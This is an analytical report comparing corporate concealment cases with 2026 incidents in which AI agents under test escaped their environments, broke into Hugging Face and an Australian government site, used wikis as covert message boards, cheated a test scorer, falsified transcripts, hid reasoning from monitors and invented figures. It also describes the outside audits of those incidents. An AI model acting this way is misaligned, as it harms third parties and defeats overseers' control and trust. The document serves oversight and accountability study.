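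The Financial Times reported in 2019 that three little-known partners had supplied the equivalent of 95% of Wirecard's 2016 operating profit before interest, tax and depreciation. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, had accused the company of misconduct for years. But its auditor, EY, had approved the accounts every year, and Germany's financial regulator treated the critics as the more likely wrongdoers. In early 2019 the regulator temporarily banned new bets against Wirecard's shares and filed a criminal complaint against journalists at the Financial Times.

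That October, Wirecard's supervisory board hired another accounting firm, KPMG, to investigate. The *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) is useful mainly for describing what the investigators could not get. Wirecard supplied some documents months late and repeatedly postponed interviews. Almost all the documents were electronic copies that KPMG could not authenticate. KPMG never received the escrow accounts' bank statements or confirmations for 2016 to 2018, or the contracts between the partners and the merchants whose payments they supposedly processed.

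Wirecard said that nobody took minutes at its management board's meetings, and it gave KPMG a list of the board's resolutions instead. KPMG later received a resolution that was not on the list and concluded that it couldn't tell whether the list was complete. Checking a list against one document from another source takes little work, and a single mismatch shows that the list can't be trusted.

KPMG could not establish whether the disputed revenue existed. In a passage quoted by Schirp & Partner, a law firm for investors, KPMG said it could not sufficiently verify around €1 billion in payments into the escrow accounts. Wirecard's *KPMG delivers report on special investigation* (2020), however, stated that no "incriminating evidence" of balance-sheet forgery had emerged. Investors who read only that statement would not have learned that KPMG had lacked the evidence to clear the company.

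Some of KPMG's provisional findings were also too reassuring. KPMG had received more than 200 million transaction records for December 2019 and had so far found no reason to significantly doubt their authenticity. EY had received letters from two banks apparently confirming the balances, but the pandemic had kept KPMG from getting its own confirmations yet. KPMG stressed that this work was unfinished.

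In June 2020 two Philippine banks that supposedly held €1.9 billion for Wirecard said the account documents were false, and Wirecard's auditor, EY, refused to sign the 2019 accounts. On 22 June, according to ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, Wirecard announced that the money was missing. It filed for insolvency three days later.

For earlier years, EY had relied on documents from the trustee and Wirecard when it should have asked the bank. Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 in 2023 and barred it from certain new audits for two years. KPMG could not use its 200 million records to establish whether the cash existed, because they came from Wirecard's own systems, but brief statements from the banks settled the question.

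### General Motors' ignition switch

In 2002 a General Motors engineer approved an ignition switch that turned too easily. A driver's knee or a heavy key ring could knock it out of position, which stalled the engine and disabled the airbags. Engineers heard about the stalling by 2005 but did not realize the fault also affected the airbags. They classified it as an inconvenience, and the company advised customers to take heavy items off their key rings.

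Over the next eight years, different people inside and outside GM came across parts of the explanation:

- In 2006 the same engineer approved a stronger switch but kept the old part number, so colleagues could not see why newer cars were safer.
- In 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper linked the switch to airbags that had failed to open in a fatal crash. Both GM and the federal regulator had his report in their files.
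- GM's lawyers settled claims over crashes in which airbags had failed, and their general counsel had to approve only settlements above $5 million.

In 2013 an engineer working for a bereaved family compared an old GM ignition switch with a new one and found that GM had changed the part without announcing it. GM began a recall in February 2014 that eventually covered about 2.6 million cars. A compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

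GM's board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the company had taken a decade to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch. He found that the directors had heard nothing about the switch before February 2014, and he mainly blamed a failure to connect facts and take responsibility. Several committees had discussed the problem without fixing it. Some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any. GM had also trained staff to avoid the word "defect" and write that a part "does not perform to design", a phrase that might not make a director realise that people could die. Valukas's law firm had often worked for GM, and some senators doubted his independence.

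In a 2015 settlement with federal prosecutors, GM agreed to pay $900 million and admitted that it had failed to disclose a deadly defect to its regulator from spring 2012 to February 2014. The law required it to report such defects within five working days. For most of the decade, a better filing system could have saved lives, but by 2012 some employees understood enough that the company needed someone who would insist on telling the regulator.

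Shareholders sued GM's directors too, but the Delaware court dismissed the case in 2015. GM's board had a system for hearing about risks, although this risk never reached the board. Boeing's directors were more exposed to liability because, according to the complaint, they had no system for hearing about safety risks.

### How the checks failed

| Company | When employees knew | What exposed it | Main weakness in the checks | Remedy the case supports |
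|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | November 2016 | A crash in October 2018 | The training group relied on two employees for updates | A shared record of design changes; regular safety reports to the board |
| Volkswagen | 2006 | Road measurements, then an employee in 2015 | The company knew the test pattern in advance | Unpredictable tests in ordinary use |
| Wirecard | Not clearly established | Banks in June 2020 | The auditor accepted documents from the company and its trustee | Confirmation directly from the bank |
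| General Motors | Stalling by 2005; airbag danger by 2012 | An expert in a lawsuit in 2013 | No one had to combine complaints, crashes and part changes | One file for each hazard; escalation by severity |

The most common weakness was relying on the company's own account. Boeing's training evaluators, Volkswagen's certifiers and Wirecard's auditor all accepted material from people with a reason to mislead them. More documents from the same people would have helped little. In three of the cases, the useful evidence came from people or institutions that could get it without the company's permission: a university with its own measuring equipment, the banks, and an engineer who could take two switches apart.

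Reports also changed or stopped on their way to senior management. Volkswagen's managers blocked warnings deliberately. At GM, cautious wording and a financial threshold kept warnings from senior people, mostly without anyone planning it. A confidential line to the board would have helped Volkswagen's engineers, who knew exactly what was wrong, more than a GM engineer who thought that stalling was an inconvenience. GM needed a person with the authority and the duty to connect the evidence, and a rule that any fault linked to a death goes to senior management, whatever the cost of settling the case.

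All four companies were eventually caught, so these cases can't show how often concealment succeeds. Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Wirecard's critics stood to profit from its collapse, and regulators hear many accusations from short sellers that come to nothing. The Wisconsin trooper's report was one among a great many crash files. The remedies in the table may not have worked, either. Volkswagen's 3-litre engine is the closest we have to a test of one, because unpredictable testing quickly found what a company presentation had concealed.

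### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Boeing's case is probably the closest to AI. Boeing accurately described its software to the people deciding on pilot training, then changed the software without updating the description it had given them. An AI company can do the same if it keeps training a model after an outside evaluator has tested it. The evaluator's report would then accurately describe a version that nobody uses. The company should have to report any material change to everyone who relied on the earlier results, including separate offices of the same regulator.

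An AI company that knows the test questions in advance can train a model to answer them safely, much as Volkswagen tuned its cars to a published speed pattern. A model may also learn to recognise tests and behave differently in them without anyone at the company intending it. The Volkswagen comparison is weaker here, because investigators would find no equivalent of the engineers who knew about the software and could admit it. Evaluators can reduce the first problem by keeping some questions secret. The second is harder, because they also have to make the test resemble normal use.

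The university could test Volkswagen's cars without the company's permission because they were already on the road. Outsiders can test a released AI model in much the same way, but usually only with its safeguards on. They can't test an unreleased model unless the company lets them.

Crashes also made Boeing's and GM's problems hard to ignore, because they left wreckage and recorded data and led to official investigations. If someone used a model to plan an attack, there might be no public trace of the model's role. The company might have a log of the conversation, but outsiders would need a reason to ask for it.

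Wirecard's remedy, having banks confirm balances by letter, is the least applicable to AI companies. A bank keeps its own record of a balance, but no one outside an AI company holds a comparable record of how dangerous a model is, and two honest experts may disagree about what a test showed. Nitrogen oxide emissions are easier to judge because they have a legal limit and an agreed unit.

Outsiders may be able to confirm that an AI test took place. An auditor could ask a contract laboratory whether it ran a trial with novices, or ask a cloud provider when a customer's computing jobs ran. The auditor could then compare the answers with the company's list of tests, as drug regulators can compare published trials with a register. This would work less well for Google and Meta, which run many of their own data centres and so hold the computing records for much of their testing.

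## Late disclosure and ignored warnings at AI companies

In 2026, models under test at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into the computers of outside organisations. The companies usually found out late, and the public found out even later. OpenAI's published account of its worst case shows, almost day by day, where warnings stopped being passed on. In 2023, OpenAI had also gone through a dispute over what its chief executive told the board.

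### OpenAI's board in 2023

On 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.

Helen Toner, one of the three, said in a May 2024 podcast interview that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She also said that Altman repeatedly gave directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked. Altman disputed her recollection.

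The law firm WilmerHale had by then reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI, interviewing dozens of people and examining more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the review, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their authority but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

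OpenAI published only a summary of the findings. It covers why the directors acted but not whether Toner's specific claims are true, so outsiders still can't tell how much information the board was missing.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

The 2026 incidents involved agents, AI systems that work on a task for a long time using tools such as a web browser. Months before OpenAI's agents attacked another company, two employees warned top executives by email that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The New York Times saw the messages and reported on them in a story that DT Next also carried.

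The employees said the company added no security measures in response. They also said colleagues had raised similar concerns for months, and that the company dismissed them or acted too slowly. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company took safety concerns seriously and had internal channels for them, but recognised "a need to move faster" on security. In the reported reply, the spokesperson did not dispute the emails. The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, but it based this part of its story on written messages as well as people's memories.

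Outsiders who reported security flaws also had trouble getting companies to listen. In July researchers at the security firm Hacktron showed OpenAI a way into its systems, and OpenAI's chief information security officer called the lengths they had gone to "pretty sad". He later apologised, and the company paid them $6,500. In September another group's report made no progress until one of its researchers contacted friends at OpenAI. Both cases involved ordinary software flaws, not safety evaluations, but they suggest that the official reporting route worked less well than knowing someone at the company.

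Staff also missed or misjudged warnings from the tests themselves, according to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. The company restricted the agents' access to the internet, but they could fetch software packages from an internal store called Artifactory. In May agents began leaving notes for one another there, and they later used flaws in Artifactory to get out onto the internet. OpenAI's staff saw parts of this at least three times:

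- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and found instances of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and found agents using Artifactory as a message board and a way through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had crashed Artifactory, responders discovered that it had been under the control of an intruder with administrator rights. They took it offline, closed the gaps they knew about and let cybersecurity tests resume on 7 July.

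The agents were back on the internet the next day, through a different flaw.

Responders found the message board eight days before Artifactory crashed, but at the time of the crash, the leaders responsible for incident response either did not know about it or did not understand what it meant. This is closer to General Motors' failure to connect its crash reports than to Volkswagen's deliberate deception. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response.

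The decision on 27 June was harder to get right at the time than it now appears. ExploitGym tasks require models to hack, so signs of agents probing a network may have looked like a test going to plan. A fixed rule would have helped the on-call staff more than better judgment. OpenAI has since adopted one for its most severe alerts. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

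OpenAI also estimates that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This supports the two employees' complaint about monitoring. But the company made the estimate itself, and it had expanded the system after learning what went wrong.

### Who learned of the intrusion, and when

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, and nobody at OpenAI noticed. The agents were looking for ways to do better on their test.

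Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were by then attacking OpenAI's own systems. The following day the staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in, and said that it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

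OpenAI therefore went public about a day after it made the connection, which is fast. But it could not easily have stayed silent, because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and had evidence pointing to OpenAI. The public was waiting for an explanation, and another company might soon have given one.

OpenAI's report says that response teams regularly briefed executives, and that the investigation was subject to review under the company's safety governance, which includes the board's Safety and Security Committee. It doesn't say when the committee first heard of the intrusion, or whether anyone had told it about the warnings in May, June and early July.

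Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the report also leaves out the instructions researchers gave the agents. OpenAI did not answer her question about them. At OpenAI's request, METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, examined only the events of 7 to 13 July, which excluded the earlier warnings. Government investigators may learn more. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in August and that other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents.

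### Incidents that came out later

On 31 July Reuters reported that OpenAI was investigating further cases of agents escaping their test environments, according to Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026). In late August a group of outside researchers searching the internet for stray AI agents found the next big case on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone could edit. Agents had made more than 15,000 edits there since May, using it to share ways of cheating on tasks and getting round OpenAI's restrictions.

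Seetharaman and Satter reported the finding for Reuters on 4 September in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. Two people familiar with the matter told them that OpenAI officials had known about it for weeks. The researchers also saw signs that OpenAI employees had repeatedly visited the site after the episode. Four people said that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to widen the company's investigation. OpenAI called the claim about its legal team false.

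OpenAI later said it hadn't disclosed the wiki activity because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. The explanation is plausible, since editing an open wiki is much less serious than breaking into servers, but it confirms that OpenAI chose not to publish. That choice left the person who ran the site to spend hours cleaning up without knowing who was responsible.

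Within days, other outsiders had found more sites. Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, describe findings from six sets of investigators, who matched usernames and strings of text from the German wiki with traces elsewhere. One counted 18 further sites and another 23. Reuters could not verify every claim, but all the investigators it spoke to put the number above ten. OpenAI did not give a number, but said its wider review had so far found nothing as severe or as large as the Hugging Face intrusion.

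The Australian government waited longer to learn of a breach of one of its own websites than the public waited to learn of the Hugging Face incident. On 18 June, an agent looking up public spending on medicines bypassed the security of a Medicare statistics website and read non-public files, though no individual medical records. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the breach on 11 August but did not tell the agency responsible for the site until 10 September, 84 days after the breach happened. OpenAI sent its warning to a public mailbox for reporting software flaws, and Australia's cyber intelligence agency did not hear about it for another five days.

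OpenAI said it had spent the month between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. A company needs time to establish what an agent did, but OpenAI could have sent a provisional warning in August, which would have let the government check its own systems sooner.

On 16 September OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a procedure for publishing cases in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. OpenAI released six such cases with it, the earliest dating from October 2025. In one, a model used an exposed access key without permission, failed to find the figures it was looking for and invented them. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI had discovered that case on 25 May, almost four months before publishing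 it.

OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", partly because it often waited until it had several cases to publish together. Under the new procedure, any employee can flag a case and ask for it to be published, but technical staff decide, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. OpenAI said the six cases were not a complete account. They did not include the Australian breach, although the company had reported it to the Australian government six days earlier.

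Internal warnings sometimes changed a decision. The New York Times story also reports that OpenAI later decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised security concerns. By then the company was under intense public scrutiny, so the decision doesn't show how executives would have treated the same concerns in the spring.

### How Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed theirs

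After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own test records for the same kind of escape, according to Tech.co's *AI Models Are Breaking Free*. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI went public, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three outside companies earlier in the year. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that nobody had detected the intrusions at the time. In August, Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company during a security test after a set-up error gave it internet access, according to NDTV Profit's *'Utterly Unacceptable’*. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in a test in May. The case was public by September, when bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* (2026), a report on the Australian breach, mentioned it.

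| Case | When it happened | When the company knew | When outsiders learned | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Break-in announced 16 July; OpenAI's role 21 July | The victim's announcement, then OpenAI's |
| OpenAI: German wiki | From May | Weeks before 4 September, according to Reuters' sources | 4 September | Outside researchers |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare site | 18 June | 11 August | Government told 10 September; public later that month | OpenAI's review of old tests |
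| Anthropic: three companies | Earlier in 2026 | Late July | 30 July | Anthropic's review of old tests |
| Meta: one company | Not clear | Not clear | August | Meta's announcement |
| Google: three companies | May | Not clear | By September | Not clear |

On this record, Anthropic did best at disclosure because it searched for intrusions without having been accused and published its findings within days. But it had missed the intrusions for months and started looking only after learning from a competitor's failure what to look for. Both companies' searches also suggest that they already had records that could reveal the problem but had not been reading them.

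The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI all reported cases months after they happened. It is hard to judge how willing Google and Meta are to disclose, because the best measure is the time between a company's discovery and its announcement, which isn't clear for either company.

In the OpenAI and Anthropic intrusions that Axios described in early August, researchers had relaxed safeguards to measure the models' abilities, and experts blamed preventable weaknesses in the test environments. These facts make the intrusions less alarming as evidence about released products, but they don't excuse late notice to the organisations that the agents attacked.

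### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's outside investigators. OpenAI and the researchers agree on these facts but on little else about the dismissals.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said the company gave him no details and put nothing in writing, and added that "talking to METR was my job." He believes OpenAI actually fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing its ability to monitor what agents think. Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to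 outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

Wang, by contrast, said that OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to that inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to remove that access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. In an open letter, the three said that she had opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive. They also wrote that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

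OpenAI says an internal investigation found breaches of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In its 9 October statement, published in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says that the breach went beyond what the letter describes, and that it has never dismissed anyone, including these researchers, for raising safety concerns. OpenAI told the broadcaster NPR, KJZZ's source, that all three had broken the rules more than once and that the problem extended beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The company also endorsed the letter's recommendations, including keeping outside assessors, and said it was finalising contracts with some.

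The company has not said publicly which information the researchers mishandled, as Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* points out, and METR declined to comment. Employers often have good reasons not to discuss individual staff. But outsiders can't choose between the two accounts without knowing what the researchers had permission to share, what they did share, and whether OpenAI had tolerated the same conduct from others. Both accounts could also be partly true, since a company might enforce a real rule more strictly against people who had become a nuisance.

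Critics see the dismissals as part of a pattern. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that under voluntary oversight a company shares what it wants and hides the rest. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so he is not a neutral observer. His article quotes Altman's response to complaints about late disclosure: "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

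The dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking to evaluators even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct. An employee who doesn't know which conversation got a colleague fired may avoid all of them. The three researchers say this is already happening, but nobody outside the company has measured it. OpenAI could reduce the risk with little effort by publishing what its staff may tell an evaluator.

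### Staff fears about unreleased models

Anonymous employees also told reporters about unreleased models. On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some wanted to keep such models for internal use, while others wanted the companies to stop training new ones.

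The sources were concerned because developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, and the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a deceptive cover story. Several employees said that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and some feared that their companies would put profit first.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company may hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills reported, neither spokesperson denied that the debates were taking place.

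Two dozen sources is a lot for a story of this kind, but the two companies employ thousands of people, and worried employees have more reason than others to talk to a reporter. The article is good evidence that some employees are seriously concerned, but only weakly indicates how many share that concern. It also doesn't establish that executives kept any particular test result from their boards.

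Outsiders depend most on leaks when a model is unreleased. California doesn't require a company to publish a model's test results until the company releases the model, and the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

### The routes by which information got out

Hugging Face learned of the intrusion from its own systems, and independent researchers found the German wiki by searching the open internet. OpenAI and Anthropic found other cases by rereading old records after a public embarrassment gave them a reason to. Reporters revealed the emails about poor monitoring and the fears about unreleased models. In these accounts, no audit or filing to a regulator uncovered the problem.

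Outsiders know much less about what reached directors. Toner says that OpenAI's board was poorly informed in 2023, and WilmerHale's published summary neither confirms nor refutes this. If the researchers' letter is accurate, at least some of them were in touch with board members in 2026, so executives did not control every route to the board. But the dates on which directors received information are not public. If the Safety and Security Committee knew about the compromised software store when cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, it either failed to use its powers or judged the risk acceptable. If it did not know, the reporting was at fault. OpenAI could publish a dated list of what the committee received without revealing anything useful to hackers.

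These cases are a poor basis for estimating how often AI companies conceal safety results. Nearly all the incidents left traces on somebody else's computers, such as edits to a wiki or stolen credentials. The searches that exposed OpenAI's agents would never find a biology test that managers quietly shelved, because it would leave no such traces. OpenAI accounts for most of the known cases, but outsiders searched hardest for its agents, and it has reviewed millions of its own test and training records. A company that has reported no incidents may have had none or may not have looked for them.

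The cases also differ too much to count together. OpenAI didn't know about one intrusion until 20 July, so it could not have disclosed its part in it before then. It knew about the Australian breach for a month before warning the government, and it decided not to publish the German wiki case at all. To calculate a rate of concealment, someone would have to list all the unfavourable results in a company's complete records and check how many reached the people entitled to them.

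## What outside investigators could see inside AI companies

On 29 July 2026, eight days after announcing its role in the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI agreed to let three outside researchers study what its agents had done. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under a contract with METR. The researchers published their terms along with their findings, so outsiders can see how much of the investigation OpenAI controlled.

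### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI first offered Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for six days in total (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI set the period they could study, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about which models took part, what the agents did and how they reasoned. Six closely resembled questions that METR had proposed for such investigations a day earlier. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

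The test probably contributed. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the required way, and agents given impossible tasks looked widely for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found one another on the improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

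The investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and from more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for data. Nor could they run the internal prototype that accounted for about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from using. METR took no fee, but it accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits to analyse the records.

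OpenAI agreed in advance that METR could describe the scope and main terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. For example, it allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning in the public version of the report, while the private version contained more than 100. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response.

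### How more data changed the findings

The investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They asked for more and received about 200. Late on the last day of the visit, they also received the full contents of the message board. In their first draft, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how OpenAI had put the data together or what was missing. On 3 August they proposed a broader set of records that would give them more assurance. OpenAI chose to continue with the existing set, saying the rest would take substantial time to assemble.

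During the second visit, the investigators estimated how much the transcripts left out. The message board held messages from all the agents that had used it, but the transcripts covered only some of those agents. The investigators picked messages at random and tried to trace each one to an agent in the transcripts. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and traced a quarter of them.

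In their second draft, on 7 August, the investigators warned that important events might be missing. Five days later OpenAI invited them back to analyse a more complete set, which it had selected with a simple search similar to one they had proposed. This time they sampled 100 messages. They found the exact action that produced each of 93 messages and matched another six to an agent in the set.

On this third visit, the investigators worked out how the agents' large joint projects had unfolded and learned that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts. If the work had ended after the planned two days, the public report would have been based on at most about a third of the relevant activity.

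An auditor who doubts that a company's records are complete could use the same method, comparing the records the company selected with a record it did not select. The check was imperfect in this case because OpenAI supplied both sets and the investigators relied partly on its assurance that the transcripts were unredacted.

OpenAI also became more forthcoming after it saw a draft that disclosed the gap. The draft may not have been the reason, since OpenAI was still conducting its own investigation of the incident and collecting records throughout August. But a company has a reason to provide missing information if it expects a reviewer to report what was missing.

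### What OpenAI kept out of scope

The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went and how well the company had investigated it. The 27 June alert and the 5 July crash fell within the agreed dates, but the investigators did not assess whether staff should have stopped the tests. They also did not examine the agents' activity in May, the agents' continued attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, or how training had produced the behaviour.

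The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* argues that METR's report may be incomplete, because OpenAI dictated the terms and limited the scope to the week of the attack. According to the article, the agents also broke into a cluster of computers inside OpenAI and obtained credentials that exposed some of its internal data to the public internet. This breach and the missed warnings are probably the most serious parts of the episode for judging OpenAI's conduct, but the investigators could not examine either of them. OpenAI's own 38-page report covers the whole two months, but METR did not see it before publication or check its claims.

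The investigators also could not establish whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face intrusion was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Bonta's statement is an allegation, but California, unlike METR, can ask a court to order OpenAI to produce its records.

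Before the investigation began, METR said a thorough one would require outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. At OpenAI in August, METR could run GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the attacking agents, but not the main model. Its agreement with OpenAI also did not cover how training had led to the attack.

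### The wish to be invited back

METR depends on AI companies more for access than for money. Companies can stop inviting it, but it accepts no payment for its assessments, and it announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge knowing that their report might discourage AI developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents, and that this influenced judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting it. They stand by their substantive claims and conclusions. They also say that OpenAI was "very forthcoming" and that the exercise set an excellent precedent.

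The praise seems fair on data access, since OpenAI gave outsiders more than a thousand unredacted transcripts while its own investigation was still under way. The admission matters more for the report's tone and emphasis than for its facts, many of which rest on counts and quotations. But readers can't tell which passages would have been harsher if the authors had not needed to keep OpenAI's goodwill.

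METR has partly solved this problem elsewhere. When it reviewed an Anthropic risk report in May 2026, it published both its original and its updated review, with an appendix describing the differences (METR, 2026). Publishing the drafts of an incident report would be harder because they contain more secrets, but a list of the main changes would help.

### A way to signal missing information

The report on OpenAI opens with a "redaction summary statement". It says that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions."

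If OpenAI had removed an important finding and refused to let METR mention the gap, METR could not have revealed the finding. But it could have used the statement at the top to tell readers that something important was missing. This helps readers judge what a company's silence means. The statement covers only information that METR saw and OpenAI then removed, so it gives no assurance about records OpenAI never supplied.

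METR had made a similar statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies. Both statements were reassuring. A November 2026 report on Anthropic showed that METR could also give less welcome news.

METR spent about 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It had access to internal data and interviewed staff, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had a year earlier. But in a passage quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR said Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk.

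Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that "we redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he explained that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. That is a plausible safety reason, but it also closely matches Anthropic's commercial interest. Because of METR's warning, readers at least know to put less weight on the published evidence.

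Not every agreement allows such a warning. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each had a researcher testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, and that the evaluators could not independently disclose redactions. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

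### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR had less freedom to choose its evidence when reviewing Anthropic's risk reports, because Anthropic had already written the argument under review. But the company supplied material that would help anyone looking for softened results. For the first review, in October 2025, METR (2025) received the unredacted report and a critical draft review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team. METR also interviewed key employees and sent the company written questions. METR concluded that the redactions were justified on balance.

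If the final report describes a danger more mildly than the internal critique does, the reviewer can ask why.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly but could have added more analysis in places. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (May 2026) was more critical, finding that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of models automating AI research. For the May review, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic invited METR back for deeper work that summer, so METR could criticise the company publicly and still get access later.

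### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised since

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic has come closer to keeping that promise. In October it gave six METR staff company laptops, office space and access to internal systems comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of information such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model design.

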